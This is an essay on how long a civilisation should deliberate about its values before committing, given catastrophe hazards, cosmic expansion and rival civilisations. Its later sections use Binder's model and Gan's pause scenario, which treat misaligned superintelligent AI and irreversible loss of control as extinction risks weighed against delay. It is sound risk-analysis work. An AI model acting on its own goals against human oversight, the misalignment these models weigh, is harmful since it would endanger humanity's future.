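Rita wants to know which of two rival theories is correct, while the arborist is working out what she already wants. London and Mohseni distinguish this from experiences that transform a person's values. A designer who started with "care about minds" and then listed the minds she meant would be refining her values. If she instead came to believe that minds do not matter at all, the theorem would not show that she had gained from the change.

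The reflection principle explains most of the remaining disagreement, although London and Mohseni do not apply it to Rita. If she follows the standard theory, she values gambling at 48 units today. After asking the oracle, she will value it at either 48 or 24, so she expects to value it at 36. This difference between her current and expected valuations violates the principle. She also violates it if she starts from the risk-averse theory, because she then values gambling at 24 today and still expects to value it at 36.

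Suppose instead that she values gambling at 36 units today, the average of its values under the two theories. She then satisfies the principle for both gambling and passing. She expects to choose an option worth 48 units half the time and one worth 32 the other half, for an average of 40. Asking gets the same score under Russell's repair, because both approaches have her trust what she will think after learning. Each theory on its own treats any later judgement that contradicts it as a mistake.

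A civilisation therefore has to ask whether it trusts its later moral judgements in this way. Designers who expect a century of honest argument have reason to trust the result, even if they can't predict it. If designers instead expect propaganda, or successors selected for obedience, they may think their civilisation's values are likely to get worse. The reflection principle would then fail, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that waiting is worthwhile.

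### When learning takes time

Most of London and Mohseni's results assume almost no penalty for refinement. Their stopping rule adds a fixed penalty for each step, but they leave random penalties to future work. Harris approaches the same problem more informally. A person always has to choose between deciding now and deliberating further, and should deliberate further if that seems worthwhile given her present considerations. For example, someone who sees a five-cent coin in the gutter should decide quickly whether to pick it up. This approach also avoids an endless regress, in which a person would have to settle how to decide, then how to decide that, and so on, before she could do anything.

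A hazard can make it better to act now than to refine a plan, even when refinement would otherwise be worthwhile. The following calculation uses London and Mohseni's model but is not theirs. Suppose a launch plan has two possible versions, worth 110 and 90 units, which the designers cannot yet tell apart. If they launch now, they are equally likely to end up with either, so the plan is worth 100 units on average. Refining the plan would let them choose the better version, a gain of 10 units if refinement took no time.

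Suppose instead that refining takes fifty years, that a catastrophe in the meantime would leave nothing, and that launching would remove the risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the fifty years is about 95.1%. Refining first is then worth 0.951 × 110, or about 104.6 units, compared with 100 for launching at once, so the designers should still refine first. At 0.3% a year, the chance of surviving falls to 86.1% and refining first is worth 94.7 units, so they should launch at once. The longest worthwhile delay is about 95 years at the lower risk and 32 years at the higher one.

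The theorem guarantees that refinement improves the plan on average, but it sets no minimum on the improvement, so any positive hazard can outweigh it. Unlike a fixed loss per step, the expected loss from a hazard grows as the plan improves, because a catastrophe would destroy everything the designers have achieved so far. A year at a 0.1% hazard reduces expected value by about 0.1 units when the plan is worth 100, and by about 0.2 units when it is worth 200.

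### Learning when failure is irreversible

Even free information can do harm if it leads people to take actions that cause a collapse. In *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk (2026) studies games in which players receive signals about a hidden state of the world and any collapse is permanent. The examples include debt defaults and revolts. Kirk judges the results by the chance of avoiding collapse over a given period, not by the players' expected payoffs.

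The harm comes from a threshold in the players' beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that they act safely if they think conditions are more than 50% likely to be good, and otherwise take an action with a 20% chance of causing collapse. If they start at 60% and learn nothing, they are safe. But suppose they receive a signal that is equally likely to raise their belief to 90% or lower it to 30%. They then take the dangerous action half the time, so their chance of survival drops from 100% to 90%. Kirk concludes that players in this position should choose less precise signals.

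This reasoning works only if the players start on the safe side of the threshold. If they start at 40% and learn nothing, they will take the dangerous action and have an 80% chance of survival. A signal equally likely to move them to 70% or 10% raises that chance to 90%. This example contradicts Kirk's claim that information is harmful close to the threshold on both sides.

Kirk's main worked example also contains an error. In it, two players each decide whether to continue or withdraw, and a single withdrawal causes a permanent default. Kirk concludes that default becomes certain as the signals become more precise, even when conditions are good, but the formula gives the opposite result because the chance of a false alarm falls to zero. Precise signals could still cause a default when conditions are bad, since the players would recognise this and withdraw.

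Irreversibility alone does not make information harmful. If a single decision-maker cared only about survival and met the conditions of Good's theorem, free information could not lower her chance of surviving, because she could always ignore it. In Kirk's games, by contrast, the players pursue their own payoffs and react to what they learn in ways that make collapse more likely. For a civilisation that deliberates as one, the launch is the irreversible step, which is a reason to learn more beforehand.

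Kirk's result is more relevant if several groups can launch. Suppose researchers publish strong evidence that simple minds can suffer, and one group decides that its rival's plan would be monstrous. That group might attack the rival or rush to launch first, although both groups would have kept talking if the question had stayed open. The finding could make everyone less safe even if it is correct. But Kirk's measure counts only survival, so it leaves out the suffering that the finding might prevent if the groups did not fight over it.

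## What delay costs in lost galaxies

In the launch example, the designers' calculations have so far left out the delay cost, d, the share of reachable resources lost each year. Trillions of stars are already shining with no one to use their energy. Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" begins with the size of this loss and then argues that it should hardly affect anyone's plans, though it might seem the strongest reason to hurry.

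### Lives lost per second

Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ a second. He repeats the calculation with ten billion biological people around each star, for readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

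Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to strongly favor settling space as soon as possible, because a delay loses only some of these lives and an existential catastrophe loses all of them. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

That estimate does not depend on the number of lives lost per second. Suppose a settled supercluster produces v units of value a year and remains usable for T years. Settling it at once yields vT, and settling it t years late yields v(T − t). The fraction lost is t/T, whatever v is, so the trade-off is the same for 10²⁹ lives a second as for ten trillion. Bostrom says only that galaxies last for billions of years, but his figure fits a usable future of about one billion. Each year of delay then loses one billionth of the total value, so losing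 1% takes 10 million years.

An extra percentage point of survival probability is worth more when the odds are poor. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% increases expected value by about 1%, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases it by 2% and would justify twice the delay.

The argument assumes that value adds up across lives, so that a person's welfare counts just as much however many others are also happy. Without this assumption, the lost lives might not outweigh other moral concerns, but the case for accepting delay to reduce risk would probably be stronger. If value grew only with the square root of the resources used, losing 1% of the resources would reduce value by about 0.5%, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify twice the delay. The figure of 10 million years also assumes the impersonal view. Bostrom returned in later work to how delay affects people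 alive now.

Discounting the future is a more serious problem for the argument. If benefits count for 0.1% less for each year before they arrive, postponing the whole future by a year reduces its value by 0.1%. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point then justifies about ten years of delay instead of 10 million. It would justify even a million years only if the discount rate were no higher than one part in 100 million a year. Bostrom assumes no discounting, though he thinks the loss would still be enormous with a little of it. One common reason to discount is that nobody may be left to enjoy the benefits, but the hazard rate h already covers that possibility, so discounting for it would count it twice.

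### How expansion removes galaxies

The loss Bostrom describes comes from stars burning while nobody uses their energy. The expansion of the universe causes a separate loss, which Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* from the standard model of cosmology. In this model, the space between groups of galaxies keeps stretching, and in the long run the distances between them double every 12 billion years.

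Light sent out today always moves at the same speed, but the gaps ahead of it keep widening. Suppose a map shows every galaxy at its present distance, and distances double every 12 billion years. The light crosses about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years. It crosses half as much in the next 12 billion, because the gaps are twice as wide, and the amount keeps halving in each period after that. It therefore never gets beyond about 17.3 billion light years on the map. Distances are currently growing slightly faster than this, and Ord's full calculation puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years.

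He calls the region inside this limit the *affectable universe*. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can now observe. A beam that leaves a year later reaches about one light year less far, so the radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast, by roughly one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. Slower spacecraft can reach far fewer galaxies, only a thousandth as many at a tenth of the speed of light, but each year of delay reduces that number by almost the same fraction.

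A million years of delay would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would still be reachable, because gravity holds the group together as the universe expands. The loss reaches 1% after about 50 million years, so a delay of up to that length would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Ord concludes that there is no real reason to rush.

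Ord's figure allows a longer delay than Bostrom's because he counts galaxies that become unreachable and ignores the light their stars give off before anyone arrives. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, but matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, so the lost starlight would matter little to a civilisation able to use black holes. Ord has suggested elsewhere that even if starlight were the main resource, the yearly loss would be about four parts in 16.7 billion, and one percentage point of risk reduction would still justify a delay of about 40 million years.

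### Rival civilisations

These estimates assume that there are no other civilisations. If others are also spreading and keep whatever they reach first, waiting lets them take galaxies that we could have had. In a calculation he calls off-the-cuff, Ord puts the yearly loss at 3f/D, where D is the average distance between civilisations in light years and f is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

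The formula can be checked with two civilisations D light years apart that set out at the same time and meet halfway, each having travelled D/2. If one starts a year late, the other has already travelled f light years, so the meeting point moves f/2 light years towards the latecomer. The radius of the latecomer's region shrinks by a fraction f/D, and its volume by about 3f/D.

If civilisations are a billion light years apart and travel at close to the speed of light, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million of the reachable galaxies. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about 3 million years. The table compares these figures with the hazard of 0.1% a year from the launch example. It assumes that committing would remove the whole hazard and that survival is otherwise almost certain.

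| Source of loss | Fraction lost per year | Time to lose one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Usable future of a billion years (Bostrom) | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Cosmic expansion (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Rivals a billion light years apart (Ord) | 1 in 300 million | 3 million years |
| Hazard of 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |

Each year of delay, the expected loss from the hazard is about 5 million times the loss from cosmic expansion and about 300,000 times the loss from distant rivals. Over a century of deliberation, the designers would run a 9.5% risk of losing everything, but would lose to expansion only one fifty-millionth of what they could reach. Rivals would cause as large an expected loss as the hazard only if they were about 3,000 light years away, well inside the Milky Way, where the formula would be unreliable because it assumes galaxies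 are evenly spread.

Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe. An apparently empty sky is weak evidence for this, because fast-moving civilisations are hard to detect before they arrive. He calculates that one spreading at half the speed of light would have covered half the distance to Earth by the time we could first see it.

The calculation also counts every galaxy that goes to a rival as a total loss. On the impersonal view, that is right only if the rival would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. If the rival would do half as much good with it as we would, the loss from delay is half as large. The formula does not cover the risk that a rival on Earth launches first, since that risk does not depend on the distances between galaxies.

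None of the long delays in the table is a realistic plan while the hazard lasts. To wait 50 million years and keep its total risk of catastrophe to one percent, a civilization would need to reduce the hazard to about one in 5 billion a year, the same rate at which expansion removes galaxies. While the hazard is above that rate, the expected loss from catastrophe is larger than the loss from expansion.

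### If dark energy is weakening

Ord's limit depends on the assumption that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Recent observations have cast doubt on this. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Its first three years of data, presented in March 2025, suggest that dark energy is getting weaker.

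Cosmologists disagree about whether to believe the result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is very convinced. George Efstathiou of Cambridge notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

The strength of the evidence for changing dark energy depends on which supernovae researchers combine with the DESI map. Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, give a range of 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations. Combining all six years of Dark Energy Survey data with DESI and the afterglow of the Big Bang gives 3.0, which *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) calls a weak preference. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation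 that large about once in 370 tries. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a newer catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also favours change.

The cost of delay depends on how dark energy will behave in future. Cosmologists describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, the universe's expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the acceleration ends and there is no such limit.

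Tasinato (2026), in *Relaxation Dark Energy*, fits the data with a model of the second kind, in which w rises gradually towards zero. When he includes supernova data, the acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, depending on the catalogue. Space keeps expanding after that, but ever more slowly, so a spacecraft that kept going could in principle reach any galaxy, no matter how long we waited to launch it.

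The reachable universe might still be finite in practice. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed before a traveller reached the most distant regions, and that in a large enough universe other civilisations would eventually claim the rest. The yearly loss would then depend on decay and on competition from other civilisations. If nothing limited the resources, d would be undefined, because it would be a fraction of an infinite total.

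Tasinato stresses that the end of acceleration is an extrapolation. His fits agree closely on when acceleration began, a period the observations cover, but not on when it will stop. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the formula most researchers fit to the DESI data can give unphysical results in the far future. Acceleration also ends in the model they propose instead, but the evidence favouring that model over constant dark energy is weak with one supernova catalogue and inconclusive with the other two.

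Dark energy's density could also fall below zero, and the universe would then collapse in a "Big Crunch". *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) describes one model with this ending. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, 2026) describes another, in which the universe lasts about 35 billion years in total. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, so about 21 billion years would remain.

A rough calculation (not Ngo's) suggests that a collapse 21 billion years away adds little reason to hurry. If space neither grew nor shrank much before the end, the number of galaxies a civilisation had reached would rise with the cube of the time since launch. The total time it could spend in them would rise with the fourth power of the time between launch and collapse. A year's delay would therefore reduce that total by about four parts in 21 billion, or one part in 5 billion. Ord's figure for endless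 acceleration happens to be the same.

The new measurements could therefore change the conclusion about whether a horizon exists without giving the designers any reason to launch sooner. In the collapse calculation, d would match a hazard of 0.1% a year only if the universe had about 4,000 years left.

### How good the settled future is

Bostrom assumes that lives in a settled universe would be worth living, and he sums up his advice as minimising existential risk. The philosopher Nick Beckstead objects that this advice does not follow, because if the long-run future matters so much, then anything that permanently changes its course matters too, including changes far smaller than a catastrophe.

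Beckstead calls these *trajectory changes* and contrasts them with speeding up progress. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later, and the world would have ended up in much the same place. But the particular men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something different, and it has been hard to change since. Beckstead thinks social norms and values might persist similarly. His amended argument is that people should make the lasting features of the future as good as possible, and that preventing catastrophe is one way to do this, but not necessarily the best.

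Bostrom replied that the idea of existential catastrophe already covers permanent lock-in to a radically worse state. He accepted that the idea is less useful if likely futures range smoothly from bad to good, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might converge on the best path over time. Beckstead agreed that much depends on whether they would converge. If they did, slightly mistaken values at launch might eventually be corrected, and the designers would gain less by deliberating first.

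Beckstead's amendment connects the astronomical waste argument to moral deliberation. Avoiding catastrophe raises the chance of a settled future, while deliberation is meant to make that future better, and a 1% gain in expected value justifies the same delay in either case. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. In the launch example, the first year of study raises expected value by about 0.4%, roughly 20 million times the loss from cosmic expansion in that year.

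A longer delay is justified when the mistake it helps prevent would be worse. Suppose study lowers the chance of launching with mistaken values from 30% to 29%, and waiting carries no risk of catastrophe. If a launch with mistaken values is worth nothing, expected value rises from 0.70 to 0.71, which would justify a delay of about 70 million years at Ord's rate of loss. If such a launch still achieves half of what was possible, expected value rises from 0.85 to 0.855, which would justify a delay of about 29 million years.

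A mistaken launch could also be worse than no launch, for example if it filled the galaxy with suffering software. If a mistaken launch scored −1 instead of 0, a launch with a 30% chance of error would have an expected value of 0.40. If the chance of error were above 50%, the expected value would be negative, and losing three galaxies a year to delay would make the outcome slightly less bad.

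## When to stop if waiting is dangerous

The designers in the launch example lose almost nothing to cosmic expansion while any noticeable hazard remains, but they still have to weigh that hazard against what they could learn by waiting. The problem of when to deploy a superintelligent AI that might be dangerous has the same structure, and Damon Binder solved it in 2021.

### Binder's model

In Binder's model, humanity faces a background risk of extinction every year, for example from bioweapons or nuclear war. Humanity can build a superintelligent AI whenever it chooses. If the AI is *aligned*, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people intend, it protects humanity from all other threats and humanity achieves its full potential. If not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

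The chance of the good outcome is the chance of surviving until deployment multiplied by the chance that the AI is aligned. Background hazards lower the chance of survival during the wait, while advances in safety research raise the chance of alignment. Humanity should therefore wait as long as further delay would raise the chance of alignment by a larger percentage than it would lower the chance of survival, and deploy when the two percentages are equal.

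Suppose each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If another year of research would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 51%, the relative gain is 2%, which exceeds the risk, so humanity should wait. If it would raise the chance only from 98% to 98.05%, the relative gain is about 0.05%, which is less than the risk, so humanity should deploy.

Binder works out an example in which the risk of a misaligned AI falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The best time to deploy is when the risk has fallen to about 1%, because another year of research would then lower it by 0.1 percentage points, just enough to offset the year's hazard. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the 1% threshold but doesn't change the threshold. Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

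If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually deploy the AI no matter how dangerous it is, because waiting forever would make extinction certain.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher hazard than humanity does, since a war could destroy it and leave most people alive. Binder concludes that it would accept a riskier AI. Under his formula, a government facing a hazard of 1% a year would deploy at a risk of about 9%. He warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to everyone, by making an AI safe enough for such a government to deploy but not safe enough for humanity. This requires an assumption beyond the model, such as that a more careful group would otherwise have deployed first. In the model alone, the government would eventually deploy at 9% anyway, so a technique that brought the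 risk straight down to 8% would help.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* discusses the same trade-off in words and concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks. Binder's condition shows that this comparison isn't enough, because how fast the AI risk falls matters more than how large it is. If an AI had a 50% chance of causing extinction and no research could change that, delay would only add background risk.

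*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies Binder's condition to pauses during AI development. Pausing for a month adds safety knowledge, which reduces the total hazard still ahead, A, by roughly a fraction m. It also exposes people to existing AI for another month, which adds a hazard w. The pause is worth taking when m × A is greater than w.

In Gan's scenario, which uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. At the start, m × A (about 0.12) is far larger than w (about 0.002), so pausing is clearly worthwhile, and a year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%. By about month 16, pausing does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

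### From unsafe AI to mistaken values

Neither model includes moral error. The adaptation below, which is not Binder's, replaces the chance that an AI is unsafe with the error probability e and adds the loss from delay, d. As in the launch example, committing to the right values scores 1, committing to the wrong ones or suffering a catastrophe scores 0, and committing removes the whole hazard.

A civilisation that waits t years survives with probability exp(−ht), and its reachable resources shrink to exp(−dt) of what they are today. The value of committing after t years is therefore:

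V(t) = exp(−(h + d)t) × (1 − e(t))

Let e′ be the yearly change in e, which is negative while study is reducing the chance of error. The best time to stop follows in four steps:

1. As t increases, the first factor shrinks at the rate h + d and the second grows by −e′ a year. The product rule gives V′ = exp(−(h + d)t) × [−e′ − (h + d)(1 − e)].
2. The exponential factor is always positive, so V rises as long as −e′ is greater than (h + d)(1 − e).
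3. Dividing both sides by 1 − e, which is also positive, gives −e′/(1 − e) > h + d.
4. The civilisation should therefore keep deliberating while this holds and stop when −e′/(1 − e) = h + d.

The left side is the proportional yearly increase in the chance of being right, and the right side is the proportion of the future's expected value that we lose by waiting a year.

### Two learning curves

To get a date from this condition, the designers need a *learning curve*, which describes how e falls over time. The two curves below are assumptions, which history may or may not support. Both start with e at 50% and fall by about half a percentage point in the first year.

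On the first curve, e = 0.5 × exp(−0.01t), so the chance of error falls by about 1% of its current level every year and halves every 69 years. Since −e′ = 0.01e, the stopping condition becomes 0.01e/(1 − e) = h + d. If h is 0.1%, d is too small to matter, and the condition holds when e is 0.001/0.011, or 9.1%. The chance of error reaches that level after 100 × ln(5.5), or about 170 years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

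Waiting 170 years is worth 0.77, compared with 0.50 for committing at once. Stopping fifty years before or after the best date would lower the value by only about 0.01. On this curve, avoiding an immediate commitment matters much more than finding the exact year to stop.

On the second curve, e = 0.5/(1 + t/100), and progress gets harder. The first halving of e takes 100 years, the second takes 200 and the third takes 400. The left side of the stopping condition is 50/((100 + t)(50 + t)). Setting this equal to 0.001 gives (100 + t)(50 + t) = 50,000, so t is 150 years. The chance of error is then still 20%, and the wait is worth 0.69.

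The table gives the best wait on each curve for several yearly losses. The last row assumes no hazard, so the only loss is from cosmic expansion, at one part in 5 billion a year. The row above it uses an upper estimate of the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes this estimate from a study of long-run historical data and the survival of other mammals.

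| Yearly loss from waiting | Steady learning | Slowing learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 years | 0 years |
| 0.1% | 170 years | 150 years |
| 1 in 870,000 (natural risks) | 840 years | 6,500 years |
| 1 in 5 billion (cosmic expansion) | 1,700 years | 500,000 years |

At a hazard of 0.1%, the designers should study for almost the same time under either learning curve, because the hazard makes them stop fairly early, before the curves differ much. Without a hazard, only expansion counts, and they continue until a year of study gains less than one part in 5 billion. With steady learning, they reach that point after 1,700 years, when the chance of error is one in 50 million. With slowing learning, they reach it after 500,000 years, about 300 times as long, and the chance of error is still one in 10,000.

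A civilisation that stopped after 10,000 of those 500,000 years would already have 99.5% of the greatest possible value, so the remaining 490,000 would add very little. The natural-risk row shows that even a civilisation that had eliminated all the dangers it created might have reason to stop long before expansion mattered, unless it could also deflect asteroids and survive eruptions.

People who study the hazard disagree widely about its size. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. After the participants had debated one another, the experts' final forecasts still implied, by Clancy's estimate, a yearly extinction risk from new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and 20 times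 as many yearly deaths.

Suppose one group put h at 0.14% and the other at 0.001%, which preserves the 140-fold ratio. With steady learning, the best wait would be about 140 years by the first estimate and 620 years by the second. With slowing learning, it would be about 120 years by the first and 2,200 years by the second. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, whose lower estimate would favour the longer wait in both cases.

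### Fast and slow learners both stop early

A civilisation that is better at learning should not necessarily deliberate longer. The next table varies the learning rate k on the first curve, with h at 0.1% and e starting at 50%.

| Learning rate (k) | Best wait | Chance of error at commitment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.2% a year | 203 years | 33% | 0.54 |
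| 0.33% a year | 232 years | 23% | 0.61 |
| 1% a year | 170 years | 9% | 0.77 |
| 10% a year | 39 years | 1% | 0.95 |

Both fast and slow learners stop early, the fast because they soon have little left to learn and the slow because a year of study gains them less than they lose to the hazard. Among exponential learning rates, a rate of roughly 0.33% a year justifies the longest wait, about 230 years. A long recommended wait therefore doesn't mean that deliberation works well. After those 230 years in danger, the designers still have almost a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

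Other kinds of learning could justify waiting more than 230 years. If a civilisation had a 50% chance of error, and its study yielded nothing for centuries and then a perfect answer, its limit would be 693 years, by the same calculation that gave 357 years for the launch designers.

The designers may not know their learning rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that k is 1% and a 50% chance that study teaches them nothing, and they never find out which is true. The best wait is then about 130 years, which is worth 0.60 on average. If they could tell that they were learning nothing, they could stop sooner and do better.

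This average includes outcomes in which waiting is worse than launching now. If study teaches nothing, waiting 130 years lowers the value from 0.50 to 0.44. Gan's regulator has a similar problem. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the regulator looks for rules whose guarantees hold at every level of research productivity it can't rule out. Designers could guarantee that waiting beats launching now only if they could rule out learning rates of 0.1% a year or less. They need much less evidence if they go by the average.

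### If a mistaken future is still worth something

So far a mistaken commitment has been worth 0. Suppose instead that it achieves half of what was possible. Launching at once is then worth 0.75, and waiting for time t is worth exp(−(h + d)t) × (1 − e/2). The rest of the analysis is the same, with e/2 in place of e.

With steady learning and a hazard of 0.1%, the designers should stop when e/2 reaches 9.1%, so they can accept an 18% chance of error. That takes about 101 years instead of 170, and the 69-year difference is the time e takes to halve. If learning slows over time, the wait also falls, from 150 years to 71.

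If a mistaken future is as bad as a good one is good, it scores −1 and the loss from an error doubles. With steady learning, the best wait then rises 69 years from the original figure, to 240 years. Designers who disagree this much about how bad a mistake would be should still all deliberate for at least a century if learning is steady.

With no hazard, halving the loss from a mistake has a smaller proportional effect, shortening the wait from about 1,700 years to 1,630 on the first curve and from 500,000 to 350,000 on the second. The shape of the learning curve still affects the wait much more.

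### If the error stops falling

Some moral mistakes may survive any amount of study, perhaps because everyone shares the same blind spot. Suppose e falls towards 20% instead of zero, with the distance to 20% shrinking by 1% a year. At a hazard of 0.1%, the best wait is then about 142 years, not much shorter than when all errors were correctable, but its value drops from 0.77 to 0.63.

If deliberation makes values worse, e rises and the stopping condition implies committing at once. That conclusion is sound only if the decline will continue, because the condition uses the present rate of learning and does not account for later changes in it. Binder acknowledges this limitation, noting that the chance of success might start to improve again after a long enough wait.

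Suppose study achieves nothing for a century and then a discovery about consciousness lowers the chance of error from 50% to 10%. Under the condition, the designers would commit immediately, because the first year brings no gain. But at a hazard of 0.1%, waiting the century is worth 0.81, compared with 0.50 for committing now. When progress is this uneven, the designers have to compare the value of every possible date to find the best one, including dates after a long stretch without progress.

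Better tools could produce such a late improvement. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes building AI systems that do original moral philosophy and point out inconsistencies in existing ethical views. If such systems were coming, the designers might study little now and much more later, but they would have to survive until then.

In Gan's 18-month scenario, pausing for a year at the start and doing extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start is month nine, but this lowers the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. Moral arguments may stay useful longer than safety methods designed for a particular AI, which would favour starting deliberation early.

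### If commitment leaves some danger behind

The 170-year figure assumes that committing ends the hazard. If a hazard of 0.04% a year remained after commitment until better defences removed it on some fixed date, only the other 0.06% would count against waiting, and the best wait with steady learning would rise to about 220 years.

If the remaining hazard never ended and stayed at 0.04% a year, the settled civilisation would last 2,500 years on average after committing, however long it had waited. Waiting would no longer reduce the number of dangerous years that followed, so if the value of the civilisation's future depended on how long it lasted, the full 0.1% would count again and the best wait would return to 170 years. The civilisation would also gain far less from getting its values right.

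In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century is as dangerous as this one, surviving this century gains only a short future. People who think the risk is high but the future is vast must believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that eventually ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with him that writers have mostly asserted this without a strong defence.

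Their own argument for expecting the danger to pass is that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The hazard can then rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. This result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and on governments choosing sensible policies. It gives no reason to think that committing to a set of values would end the danger.

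### If the hazard changes over time

A civilisation may also become safer as it deliberates. Suppose h starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, the same pace as e on the first curve. The total risk of catastrophe is then at most 9.5%, however long the wait. The designers should keep deliberating for about 1,700 years, as they would with no hazard, because the yearly gain from study stays larger than the shrinking danger.

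The result is different when a short dangerous period lies ahead. Suppose h is 1% a year for fifty years and zero afterwards, again with steady learning. Under the stopping condition, the designers should launch now, which is worth 0.50. Launching after fifty years, just as the danger ends, is worth only 0.42. But if they survive those fifty years, they can study safely for another five hundred, and this plan is worth 0.61 today.

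Whether the hazard falls depends partly on what else happens during the wait. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A society that stops developing therefore faces the same hazard forever, and if that hazard is above zero, an eventual catastrophe is certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and the early years of biotechnology again, and if such shocks happened enough times, one of the repeats would end in disaster.

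In this model, faster technological progress never increases the total risk, because society passes through each dangerous stage more quickly. The result assumes that all technologies speed up together and that the danger comes from being at a given stage. If the danger comes instead from developing something new, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress has no clear effect on the total risk. They note that a society could do better by choosing what to speed up, for instance vaccines before tools for engineering pathogens.

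This is an argument against the designers freezing everything else while they think. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that much earlier work wrongly treats stagnation as perfectly safe, although risky technologies may already exist. Deliberating about values while continuing to develop defences would be safer than a complete standstill, if people can keep defensive technology separate from harmful technology. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that any such separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

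### Lock-in that nobody chose

The calculations so far leave out the risk that values get locked in without anyone choosing them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* warns that if humanity builds strong AI and does not then take time to reflect, the AI may amplify whatever values are around and carry them into the future. The essay *is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk*, a draft whose author does not yet endorse its conclusions, says that rapid technological change could lead humanity to unknowingly take paths it is very unlikely ever to reverse.

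The stopping condition can include this risk. Let u be the yearly chance of unchosen lock-in and g the value of the future that results. After t years, the designers could commit to a future worth 1 − e on average. If lock-in comes first, they get g instead and lose the difference. Leaving out d, they should stop when:

−e′ = h(1 − e) + u(1 − e − g)

The first term on the right is the yearly expected loss from catastrophe, which destroys everything. The second is the yearly expected loss from lock-in, which destroys only the advantage a considered commitment would have had.

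Suppose u is 0.1% a year, chosen only to match the hazard. If lock-in preserves today's values, which have a 50% chance of being right, g is 0.5. If lock-in leads to a worthless future, g is 0 and lock-in has the same effect as a catastrophe.

| Hazard (h) | Unchosen lock-in (u) | Steady learning | Slowing learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 170 years | 150 years |
| 0.1% | 0.1%, today's values | 139 years | 119 years |
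| 0.1% | 0.1%, worthless future | 110 years | 85 years |
| None | None (expansion only) | 1,700 years | 500,000 years |
| None | 0.1%, today's values | 240 years | 270 years |
| None | 0.1%, worthless future | 170 years | 150 years |

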